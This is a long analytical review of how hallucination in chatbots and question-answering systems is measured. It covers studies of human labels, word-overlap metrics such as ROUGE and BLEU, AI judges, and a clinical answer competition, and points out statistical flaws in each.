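| Entailed | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Hallucinated | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partly hallucinated | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
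| Uncooperative | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |

By this count, 62% of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contained unsupported content, compared with 74.4% by the crowd workers' count. Dziri and colleagues take the crowd workers' figure as a sign that the result holds in a larger sample. It does confirm that most replies go beyond the snippet, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 19). The crowd workers probably applied a stricter standard, since they were first asked whether the reply contained any unsupported information and were reminded that even a reply on the right topic might do so.

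Kappa was 0.89 for the linguists and 0.75 for the crowd workers. If both groups used the five labels in the proportions shown above, two linguists gave the same label to about 92% of replies and two crowd workers to about 82%. But even if each group is consistent, the two groups can have different standards for calling a reply supported. To find out which group was right when they disagreed, researchers would have to give both groups the same replies and examine those they labeled differently.

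The crowd workers' high agreement was probably due largely to their training. They had passed a 14-question test, and the researchers checked their work daily and sent them feedback. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) recruited crowd workers without such training to judge whether texts were consistent with a source. Three people labelled each of 400 examples, and their kappa was only 0.07. Two experts, both members of the research team, reached 0.49 on a harder set of 222 examples, and 0.85 after discussing their disagreements. The 0.85 shows that they could settle most disputes, but it does not measure independent agreement.

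### What faulty references do to a metric

Suppose the museum employee had written a chattier reference reply, "i go every sunday it opens at nine". A chatbot that answers "i go every sunday" gets an F1 of 0.67, although it has never been to the museum and doesn't give the opening time. The correct answer "the museum opens at nine" gets 0.46.

The Facebook study of retrieval chatbots computed its ordinary F1 scores against replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. Unsupported remarks in those replies may be one reason F1 rose so little when hallucination fell so much. Because human replies may be unsupported, Dziri and colleagues compared the roughly 12,000 labelled chatbot replies in their BEGIN collection only with the knowledge source.

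Another solution is to correct the references. For Dziri and colleagues' FaithDial, trained crowd workers checked about 25,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and rewrote most of them. They found unsupported content in 71.4% of the originals. When one user asked, "Do you surf?", the original writer claimed to love it. The rewritten reply is that a virtual bot can't surf, followed by a fact about surfing from the snippet. In a check of 500 rewritten replies, 94.4% were faithful to their snippets.

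The team then trained T5, a Google language model, on each version and had people judge 200 replies from each chatbot. Hallucination, meaning unsupported content, fell from 55.8% of replies with the original training data to 23.2% with the corrected data. The overlap scores changed little. Against the corrected references, BLEU rose from 9.5 to 10.3 and ROUGE from 32.9 to 33.9, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 against the source fell from 61.7 to 59.2, probably because the workers were told to paraphrase the snippets rather than copy them.

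Across the eight chatbots that people judged, the Spearman correlation between hallucination rate and BLEU against the corrected references is −0.90, so BLEU ranked the chatbots almost as people did. The correlation between hallucination rate and F1 against the source is +0.62, so chatbots whose replies overlapped more with the source tended to hallucinate more.

This is a good result for BLEU, but it probably overstates how well BLEU detects hallucination. Five of the eight chatbots had been trained on corrected replies, and they could raise their BLEU scores by imitating the style of those replies as well as their faithfulness. These five also hallucinated much less than the other three, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between the two groups.

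### Unsupported does not mean false

The audit first describes hallucination as "factually incorrect statements", but it counts any statement that the snippet doesn't support, even a true one. In one conversation about *The Social Network*, the writer correctly mentions that Justin Timberlake is in the film, but the snippet covers only the start of the plot, so the reply appears among the hallucinated examples. The judges did not check whether unsupported statements were true, so the 62% doesn't measure how many replies were false.

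Much of the unsupported content was disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experience, which could not be checked. The linguists also labelled what each reply was doing, such as asking a question or giving advice, and disclosure accounted for 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. If the Wizard of Wikipedia figure applies equally to full and partial hallucinations, about 30% of the replies in that dataset contained mainly unsupported content of other kinds, including facts that may have been true.

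The writers had good reason to add personal remarks. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment* that the writers' instructions asked for a fun and engaging conversation. Calling such remarks errors is unfair to the writers, but they can still be a problem in training data. One chatbot trained on the original replies falsely told a user, "I'm a nurse and I know a lot about EMS" (emergency medical services), which a nurse could have written truthfully.

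Kamei and colleagues propose separating the sentences that need a fact check from those that don't, such as agreement and personal opinions. Of their 1,317 labelled sentences, 39.9% gave objective information and 41.0% expressed an opinion or experience. Their best classifier was right about 88% of the time. That is useful for sorting, but any factual sentence it mistakes for an opinion would go unchecked.

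Other tests include a similar step. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of datasets for testing consistency metrics, describes one called DialFact, which first records whether a reply contains anything verifiable, and then whether evidence from Wikipedia supports the reply, refutes it or is insufficient. The last two outcomes separate false statements from merely unsupported ones, a distinction that the five labels lack. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, also records whether a reply has factual content before recording whether that content is hallucinated.

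*HalluHard* (2026) instead defines a hallucination as a statement supported by neither the supplied documents nor what the model learned in training. A chatbot that had learned about Timberlake's role could then mention it without penalty. Since outsiders can't easily see what a model has learned, the test requires the model to quote its sources word for word.

Marking individual words would also help with partly hallucinated replies, where one unsupported remark may appear beside several supported facts. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 texts in which people marked the faulty words. The share of marked words in summaries ranges from 3% in one of its source datasets to 46.6% in another. Huang and Lane think this is partly due to differences in the judges' guidelines and in the models that wrote the summaries. Judges who mark individual words therefore still seem to need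 to agree on what counts as a hallucination.

### Supported replies that ignore the conversation

The linguists also labelled 200 replies per dataset from each of three chatbots. GPT-2 was a general language model from OpenAI, DoHA processed the snippet and the conversation separately, and CTRL was a version of GPT-2 trained to stay close to the snippet. The table gives the results for Wizard of Wikipedia, with ROUGE-L computed against the snippet.

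| Writer | ROUGE-L | Fully or partly hallucinated | Supported and fits the conversation | Supported but doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.1 | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 27.0 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 30.6 | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 51.3 | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

CTRL hallucinated in 45 fewer replies per hundred than GPT-2, but most of this gain was in supported replies that were useless because they didn't fit the conversation. These rose by 38 per hundred, while supported replies that did fit rose by only about 8. A developer who looked only at hallucination would think CTRL was much better than GPT-2, and ROUGE-L would seem to confirm it.

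CTRL's training explains much of this. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) attached three codes to every human reply in the training data. The codes recorded whether the reply used the first person, what share of its words came from the snippet, and whether a classifier judged that the snippet implied it. The trained chatbot always writes its replies with the codes set to no first person, high overlap and implied by the snippet. None of the codes concerns the user's last message, so a chatbot can satisfy all three by reciting the snippet.

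Metrics that measure overlap with the source, including Knowledge F1, reward the same behavior. The uncooperative reply about marketing has 16 words, nine of which match the ten-word snippet, so its Knowledge F1 is 0.69. A better answer to the job seeker's question might be "i am a bot but marketing is about keeping customers happy", but it shares only "marketing" and "is" with the snippet and scores 0.19.

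The 42% is easy to misread because the judges applied the "uncooperative" label only to supported replies. They counted an unsupported reply that ignored the user as hallucinated, so GPT-2's 3.6% is not its total rate of off-topic replies. A fairer comparison uses only the supported replies. Among these, 68% of CTRL's didn't fit the conversation, compared with 26% of people's. The audit team also had to rebuild CTRL because its makers had not released the code, so the original might have behaved somewhat differently.

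The FaithDial evaluation had a similar result for a version of CTRL based on T5. Among the chatbots trained on the original replies, this version had the highest F1 against the source, at 65.2. But people rated its supported replies 1.97 on average for cooperativeness, compared with 2.97 for plain T5. The stated scale was 1 to 4, but one published average for another quality is 0.92, so the exact range is uncertain.

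The FACTS Grounding test disqualifies supported replies that don't answer the request, and the appropriateness scale in the DSTC competitions served a similar purpose.

### The BEGIN benchmark

BEGIN contains 12,288 replies by GPT-2, T5, DoHA and CTRL models trained on the same three datasets. People labelled each reply as fully supported, not fully supported or generic. About 70% of the replies contained unsupported information, with CTRL having the lowest rate at 30.8%.

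Dziri and colleagues used these labels to test BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1 against the source, along with several other metrics. Supported replies had higher median scores, but the ranges overlapped too much to infer a single reply's label from its score. Generic replies also had lower median scores than unsupported ones. A reply that admits ignorance would therefore tend to score worse than one that makes something up, although it is usually safer.

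The metrics did worse when the source was long. For the two datasets with long sources, supported and unsupported replies received nearly identical scores. Part of the reason, at least for F1, is arithmetic. If a reply of c words shares m words with a source of r words, then

F1 = 2m / (c + r)

A 20-word reply copied entirely from a 27-word snippet scores 40/47, or 0.85. The same reply copied from a 271-word source, the average length for TopicalChat in this study, scores 40/291, or 0.14. The reply is fully supported in both cases, so scores from datasets with different source lengths are not comparable.

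Metrics designed to measure more than shared words did somewhat better in some cases. Q2, a question-based metric, still separated supported from unsupported replies when the wording differed from the source, but it didn't distinguish generic replies from unsupported ones. The team also trained classifiers to predict the three labels, and the best reached an average F1 of 46% across them. F1 here combines the precision and recall of the predictions and doesn't measure word overlap.

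Individual human judges matched the majority label with a precision of 96.4%. This figure is inflated because each judge's vote counted toward the majority, but this inflation is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

A perfect score on BEGIN would not reveal CTRL's main fault, which is reciting snippets that don't fit the conversation. The benchmark has no label for such replies, so it counts them as fully supported. It also doesn't distinguish false statements from unsupported or off-topic ones. The team tried to separate these in a pilot study but found the boundaries too hard to define.

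The labels may contain errors. Nahum and colleagues examined 160 examples from an earlier edition of BEGIN, which had labels for single sentences from two chatbots. They found that 21.2% of the labels were wrong. In one example, a chatbot's sentence about Hillary Clinton was "She is the nominee in 2016." The source contained the same claim, but the original label was "inconsistent". The error rate may be lower in the current edition, which has different replies and labels.

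GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% after experts corrected the labels in BEGIN and three other datasets. The method favoured this result because the experts re-read only the examples on which a group of language models, including GPT-4, disagreed with the original label. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the group's answer, and errors that the models shared with the original judges remained. For a fairer estimate, experts would need to re-read a random sample of all the examples.

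## ROUGE, an AI judge and human labels on the same answers, 2025

BEGIN used human labels to test metrics, but developers of hallucination detectors often use a metric to produce the labels. A detector estimates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, usually without looking anything up. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question ten times. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. A common shortcut is to count an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score against a reference is below 0.3. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, checked whether this shortcut works.

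Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from three collections: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The reference answers are mostly a few words long. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read each question, reference answer and model answer, and labelled the model's answer correct, incorrect or a refusal.

"Hallucination" in this study means any answer that isn't correct, including a refusal. In one setting, Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals all count as hallucinations even though they contain no false claim. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues surveyed 64 studies in which people evaluated hallucinations, in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, and found that definitions of the term vary substantially.

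### How a correct answer falls below 0.3

One question was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1:

ROUGE-L = 2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 = 0.15

A ROUGE cutoff of 0.3 can label a correct answer a hallucination because the answer is too long. If an answer of c words contains the whole reference of r words in order, its score is 2r / (c + r). This reaches 0.3 only if c is at most 5.67 times r, so when the reference is one word, any answer longer than five words fails. If the reference is "1813", the answer "It was published in 1813" passes with 0.33, but "The novel was published in 1813" fails with 0.29.

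Janiak and colleagues found that answers longer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below the threshold. By the same formula, a correct answer of 100 words would need a reference of at least 18 words to pass.

ROUGE also passes some wrong answers. When asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model answered "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the answer scores 0.5 and passes.

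### Two hundred answers with human labels

For the human study, Janiak and colleagues selected 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Three volunteers, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, labelled each one. Their labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.80.

In the table, precision is the share of a method's flagged answers that people also marked as hallucinated. Recall is the share of the answers people marked as hallucinated that the method also flagged. The last two columns follow from the published figures, which fit only one set of whole numbers.

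| Method | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people | Hallucinations flagged (of 70) | Correct answers flagged (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 | 67 | 100 |
| AI judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 | 67 | 24 |

ROUGE missed only three hallucinations, no more than the AI judge, but it wrongly rejected most of the correct answers. The paper first describes this correctly, but in the next paragraph it wrongly states that ROUGE has high precision and misses many errors.

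In the museum example, a false reply scored high because it copied the reference's wording. That is less likely when the reference is only one or two words, because a reply with the wrong name or date usually shares no words with it. With such short references, low scores for long correct answers are a much bigger problem.

### A test set built from disagreements

Janiak and colleagues deliberately included cases in which ROUGE and the AI judge gave opposite labels when they chose the 200 answers. This uses people's time efficiently, because cases where the two methods agree can't show which is better. But it also makes the error rates different from those in a random sample.

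Suppose two methods label 1,000 answers. They agree on 900 and are both right about 860 of these. On the other 100, method A is right 80 times and method B 20 times. Over all the answers, A is right 94% of the time and B 88%. On a test set made only of the disagreements, A is right 80% of the time and B 20%. The gap grows from 6 points to 60, and the test set leaves out the 40 errors that both methods made. Researchers can correct for this by labeling some of the agreements and some of the disagreements, then weighting the results by the true size of each group.

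The paper doesn't report how many of the 200 answers ROUGE and the AI judge disagreed on. Each missed three of the 70 hallucinations, but ROUGE wrongly flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers and the judge flagged 24. They therefore disagreed on between 76 and 130 answers, not all 200 as an appendix implies.

These results firmly support the AI judge over ROUGE. The judge was right on 173 answers and ROUGE on 97, and this lead of 76 must come from answers on which the two disagreed. There were between 76 and 130 such answers. If there were 76, the judge was right on all of them. If there were 130, it was right on 103 (79%) and ROUGE on the other 27. People therefore agreed with the judge in at least 79% of the disagreements. If the team drew the answers at random, roughly the same should hold for Mistral's other answers to NQ-Open.

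ROUGE's precision of 0.401 comes from a selected sample and is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary answers. Of the answers that ROUGE flagged in the full datasets, the AI judge also rejected an average of 63% for Mistral and 73% for Llama. These figures rely on the judge's labels, and the judge is somewhat stricter than the human labelers, but they suggest that the selected sample makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is.

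### What happened to the detectors

Janiak and colleagues then tested the detectors twice, once with ROUGE's labels and once with the AI judge's. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for NQ-Open. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about its own words, while Eigenscore and eRank are calculated from the numbers inside the model as it answers.

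| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, AI judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, AI judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral. This is the loss in score (0.268) divided by the new score. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives 31%. Even that understates the drop, because guessing would still score 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

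The AI judge's labels also change which of the four detectors looks best. With ROUGE labels, eRank beats the other three on both models, but with the AI judge's labels semantic entropy does, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have picked the wrong detector.

The conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is overstated. For Llama, perplexity's score barely changed on NQ-Open with the new labels, and the average scores of both perplexity and semantic entropy over the three datasets rose slightly.

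ROUGE can also mislead researchers about the answering model's accuracy. When the prompt included five sample questions with very short answers, Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8% to 20.9% by ROUGE but fell from 39.0% to 35.8% by the AI judge. The ROUGE score rose because Mistral had learned from the samples to answer in the format of the references.

The new labels also contain errors. In the human study, the AI judge was wrong about 27 of 200 answers, nearly always because it was too strict. Janiak and colleagues compared its labels with those of the larger GPT-4.1 and found agreement (kappa) between 0.85 and 0.94 on the three datasets, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a newer set of test questions for detectors. It reports that noisy labels hurt detection and that a plain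 AI judge was competitive with specialized detectors.

### Answer length

Length alone has the highest AUROC in both columns that use ROUGE's labels. It reaches 0.934 for Mistral because ROUGE marks most long answers as wrong, so any detector that responds to length appears to work. Eigenscore and eRank have Pearson correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 with the length of Mistral's answers. In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained no new facts.

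Answer length still helps somewhat to detect wrong answers when the AI judge supplies the labels, because wrong answers did tend to be longer. With sample answers in the prompt, the average length of ten answers to the same question had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, just behind semantic entropy (0.732) and ahead of Eigenscore (0.694). For Llama, the gap was wider, with 0.721 for length and 0.773 for semantic entropy.

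The team varied the instructions to test whether length causes errors. Mistral was right 69.7% of the time when asked to be as brief as possible and 60.4% when asked for a detailed answer. The team concludes in the main text that length contributes to hallucination, but argues in an appendix that length is a consequence of how the model reasons and doesn't directly cause hallucination. The experiment can't show which is right, because asking for detail changes what the model writes as well as how much, and every extra statement is another chance to be wrong.

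In the same experiment, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones when the model was told to be brief (65.7 against 29.5), but practically the same length when it was told to be detailed (197.1 against 196.9). Janiak and colleagues suggest that the model follows a request for brevity more reliably when it is confident. If so, a long answer would indicate doubt only when the user had asked for a short one.

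### Planting errors to test the judges

AI judges did much better than ROUGE here, but the labels only marked answers as right or wrong. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic methods also detect how wrong an answer is. They took 100 Google search questions with paragraph-long reference answers. A language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of each answer, then four versions that each kept the previous version's errors and added more, such as a changed date or name. In the last version, about 80% of the facts were false.

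The team compared two approaches. In the first, one of six open models read the question, the reference and an answer, then graded the answer from 1 to 5. In the second, a program split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. The popular tool RAGAS does this with GPT-4o mini. The team also built a cheaper variant, in which an open model splits the answer and a small classifier checks the claims.

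The table shows how closely the scores followed the five error levels. Kendall's tau is the share of version pairs in which the version with more errors scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. Scores should fall as errors increase, so −1 is the best possible result for both measures.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
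| Overall grade | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Overall grade | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Claim by claim (RAGAS) | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim by claim (cheaper variant) | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim by claim (cheaper variant) | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

All the AI judges detected the errors to some extent, even Prometheus 2, which did worst although its makers had trained it specifically for grading. Checking individual claims worked better. The two rows for Llama 3.3 70B give the most informative comparison, because both approaches used the same model and the confidence intervals for its Pearson correlations don't overlap. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that claim-based methods significantly outperform AI judges, but those methods also rely on AI models, so the weakness seems to be asking for one overall grade.

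The design favors claim checking because the versions differ in how many facts are false, which is almost exactly what a claim checker counts. A judge has only five grades and must use all five to avoid a tie. Some planted errors also leave the main point unchanged. For the question "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", even the worst version names the vice president. A judge that rated this version mostly useful would score lower in this test, though the grading instructions did require accuracy on all essential points.

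Two human evaluators checked the planted errors for only 20 of the questions. They compared each version with one written by an expert and chose which better matched the intended level. They rarely preferred opposite versions, but they gave the same verdict on only 41 of 80 pairs, with a kappa of 0.11. The check therefore gives limited support to the claim that the model's errors are as good as an expert's, and it doesn't show that readers would find each level worse than the one before.

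The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper and used older open models as judges, so the results may not apply to the best judges of late 2026.

### How often newer judges agree with people

AI judges are most reliable when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an AI judge and a human annotator gave the same label to 98–100% of short factual answers, depending on the type of question. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long tasks, reports 92.7% agreement on 300 answers by GPT-5.2.

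Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Each question has two documented answers, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's date of birth, and the judge had to decide whether a model gave both, one or neither. Given the verified answers, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels in 90% to 93% of cases, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88.

An AI judge can agree with the final human labels more closely than the human annotators agree with one another. *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, compared five AI judges with human labels for factual consistency and found kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was 0.61. Kappa and alpha are not identical measures, but such a result is plausible because a majority vote removes some of the individual annotators' mistakes.

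An AI judge can agree with people on most answers and still be biased towards rejecting them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had people check an AI judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. People agreed with 88.3% of the verdicts, but the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.0% according to people and 62.1% according to the judge.

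A developer can correct for such a bias with a sample of human labels. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, f the share of correct answers that it rejects, and q the share of all answers that it rejects. The true share of wrong answers, w, then satisfies

q = s × w + f × (1 − w), so w = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the legal judge, s is 27.1/28.0 = 0.97 and f is 10.8/72.0 = 0.15. If it rejected half of a new batch of answers, the estimated share of wrong answers would be (0.50 − 0.15)/(0.97 − 0.15), or 43%. This estimate works only if the judge has the same error rates on the new batch. The rates must also come from a random sample, so the 200 answers in the ROUGE study would not be suitable.

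Without a reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that this knowledge may not cover recent events, rare subjects or specialized fields, so the judge may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible invention. The paper proposes that the judge look for evidence when it is unsure, and pass the answer to a person if it is still unsure.

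An AI judge did much worse on answers from a real university chatbot. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people and GPT-5.4 graded 43 answers about postponing exams on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 saw the policy passages that the chatbot had retrieved. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.40 for groundedness and only 0.14 for correctness, while pairs of human raters averaged 0.87 and 0.60. GPT-5.4 was too lenient on correctness, with an average grade 0.20 points higher than people's, whereas the legal judge was too strict, so the direction of the bias can't be assumed in advance.

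GPT-5.4's average grade for groundedness was within 0.04 points of the human average despite the modest kappa, because the grades that were too high and those that were too low nearly cancelled out. The university could therefore have relied on it for the overall average but not for single answers.

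## Clinicians' ratings and automatic rankings of answers to patients, 2025

A hospital choosing software to draft answers to patients' questions has to compare whole systems, so it needs reliable averages. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, tested whether automatic scores rank such systems in the same order as expert raters, who were medical students. They conclude that the automatic rankings "closely matched expert ratings" when clinicians had written the reference answers.

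### One hundred questions about hospital stays

The test cases come from a collection that Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) describe in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*. They took real questions from a public health forum and matched each to the hospital notes of a different patient with a similar history, changing details such as "mother" to "father" where needed. Clinicians marked which sentences of the notes were essential to an answer and wrote a reference answer of about 72 words. A second person reviewed each answer and kept 81% of its wording, excluding very common words.

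One question is about an 88-year-old woman who went to hospital after hitting her head. Her child asks whether the antibiotics she received there were necessary. Two of the eight numbered sentences in the notes are essential. Her oxygen was low and a chest X-ray showed that she was developing pneumonia (sentence 5). The staff started antibiotics right away and she improved (sentence 6).

The 28 systems, all built on large language models, came from a 2025 competition. Each system had to answer in no more than 75 words and cite the sentences it used. The systems produced 2,800 answers to 100 questions, and three students judged each answer.

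### What the students judged

The students answered three questions about each answer:

- Does it answer the patient's question? (yes, partially or no)
- Does it use the notes? (yes if they support at least one statement, "refutes" if they contradict at least one, otherwise no)
- Does it use general medical knowledge? (yes, no, or "conflicting" if the knowledge is wrong or contradictory)

| Question | Most common label | Agreement between two students | Kappa |
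|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | yes, 45.5% | 58.1% | 0.35 |
| Uses the notes | yes, 82.6% | 76.5% | 0.22 |
| Uses general knowledge | no, 68.9% | 62.2% | 0.16 |

Soni and Demner-Fushman call this moderate agreement, which somewhat overstates it. On the second question, two students who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 70% of the time.

None of the questions asks whether everything in the answer is true. An answer with one supported statement and several invented ones can get a "yes" for using the notes. The third question also rewards adding information, because "yes" adds 1 point to a system's score, "no" adds 0 and "conflicting" subtracts 1. An answer that reports the notes perfectly and adds nothing therefore scores lower than one with a correct general remark about pneumonia.

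The students disagreed most about which answers contradicted the notes, the most important kind of error. They used the label "refutes" 615 times, but at least two of the three agreed on it for only 101 answers, so at least three quarters of the answers that anyone labeled this way had only one such vote. As a result, the published estimates of how many answers contradict the notes differ by method, from 3.6% by majority vote to 14.0% by MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each judge is and weights the labels to match.

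The instructions may have added to the confusion. Their example labels an answer about viral meningitis "refutes" on the grounds that the notes rule out a viral cause. But the notes describe the meningitis as "likely caused by a virus" and rule out only bacteria, Lyme disease and one particular virus.

### Scoring citations and wording

The first group of automatic scores depends only on which sentences an answer cites. Precision is the share of cited sentences that are essential, recall is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A lenient version also accepts sentences that clinicians marked as supplementary (helpful but not necessary).

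The second family compares the answer's text with a reference. Besides BLEU and ROUGE, it includes SARI, which was developed for text simplification and scores the words a system keeps, adds and deletes. Three other scores are meant to compare meaning. BERTScore matches words that a language model represents similarly, AlignScore uses a trained model to estimate whether two texts are consistent, and MEDCON compares the medical concepts in the two texts.

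The table applies both ideas to three published answers about the antibiotics. Word overlap is the simple F1 from the museum example, calculated here against the clinician's answer.

| Answer | Students' verdict | Citation F1 | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The antibiotics treated pneumonia, which the X-ray had shown | Best on all three questions | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| They were a precaution against infection after the head injury | Worst on notes and knowledge | 0.33 | 0.27 |
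| There is no information on whether they were necessary | Worst on answering the question | 0 | 0.24 |

The best answer ranks first on both scores, but the citation score depends only on which sentences an answer cites. The false answer about a precaution would have a citation score of 1.00 if it cited sentences 5 and 6 instead of 2, 3, 6 and 7.

Citation scores also depend on which sentences are labeled essential, and that choice is debatable. Clinicians who reviewed the first set of labels kept 77% of them, and a later reviewer kept 85% of the clinicians' versions. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports the competition's results before and after such a revision. One team, ArgHiTZ, fell from first to twelfth on citation F1 although its answers had not changed.

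### How well the rankings matched

Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the 28 systems by each automatic score and by the students' labels, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. They combined the labels in two ways, by adding up the points and by using MACE, and the ranges below cover both.

| Students' question | Automatic score | Compared with | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 |
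| | ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.41 to 0.44 |
| | AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| | BLEU | Notes | −0.39 to −0.38 |
| | SARI | Notes | −0.43 to −0.40 |
| Uses the notes | SARI | Notes | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| | BLEU | Notes | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| | Citation F1 | Essential sentences | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| | Citation precision | Essential sentences | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Uses general knowledge | BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.48 to 0.55 |
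| | AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.35 to 0.40 |

A tau of 0.56 means BERTScore put about 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the students. Kendall's tau tends to be lower than other correlations on the same data, and 0.56 would typically correspond to a Pearson correlation of nearly 0.8. The 95% confidence interval for tau is roughly 0.35 to 0.7, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. But "closely matched" is too strong, because BERTScore reversed more than one pair in five and was the best of many candidates.

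BERTScore is probably better at finding weak systems than at choosing between good ones. Nine systems scored between 40.2 and 42.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the lowest scored 19.1.

SARI did better than the citation scores on the use of the notes. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest that this is because most systems choose their citations in a separate step before writing, so a citation score mainly tests that step. Precision may have done worst because a student needed only one supported statement to answer "yes", so extra citations did not lower the rating. The 2026 competition scores the choice of sentences and the written answer as separate tasks (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026), but still uses BLEU, ROUGE and the other text scores for the answers.

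### The entry that copied the question

The 2025 competition first used references that a program had assembled from the patient's question, the clinician's version of it and the essential sentences. Hwang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *DMIS Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2025* that, on practice cases, a summary of the relevant sentences scored 31.7 for similarity to the reference, while joining the two questions to the copied sentences scored 52.9. Their team therefore submitted the joined text and finished first of 24.

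The organizers then switched to clinician-written references, and DMIS Lab dropped to 19th. Its similarity score fell from 48.8 to 15.4, the lowest of all. The organizers revised the sentence labels at the same time, but the team's citation F1 fell only from 58.6 to 52.8, so most of the drop came from the new references.

A simpler test in the dataset paper had a similar result. A program that copied the note sentences most similar to the question scored 45.0 against the assembled references, while the best language model scored 33.4. Against the clinicians' answers, the program scored 30.3 and the best model scored 33.8.

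Copying also explains why BLEU and SARI correlated negatively with answering the question but positively with using the notes. The students' main complaint about answers that scored badly on answering the question was that they rephrased the notes without addressing what the patient had asked. Such answers use the evidence and overlap heavily with it. The chatbot CTRL had the same fault when it recited Wikipedia snippets.

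Soni and Demner-Fushman found mixed evidence on AI judges in healthcare and did not test them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) has since collected 13 studies that correlate AI judges' scores with experts' scores. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The lower ones are mostly for open-ended counseling and for clinical texts judged on several qualities.

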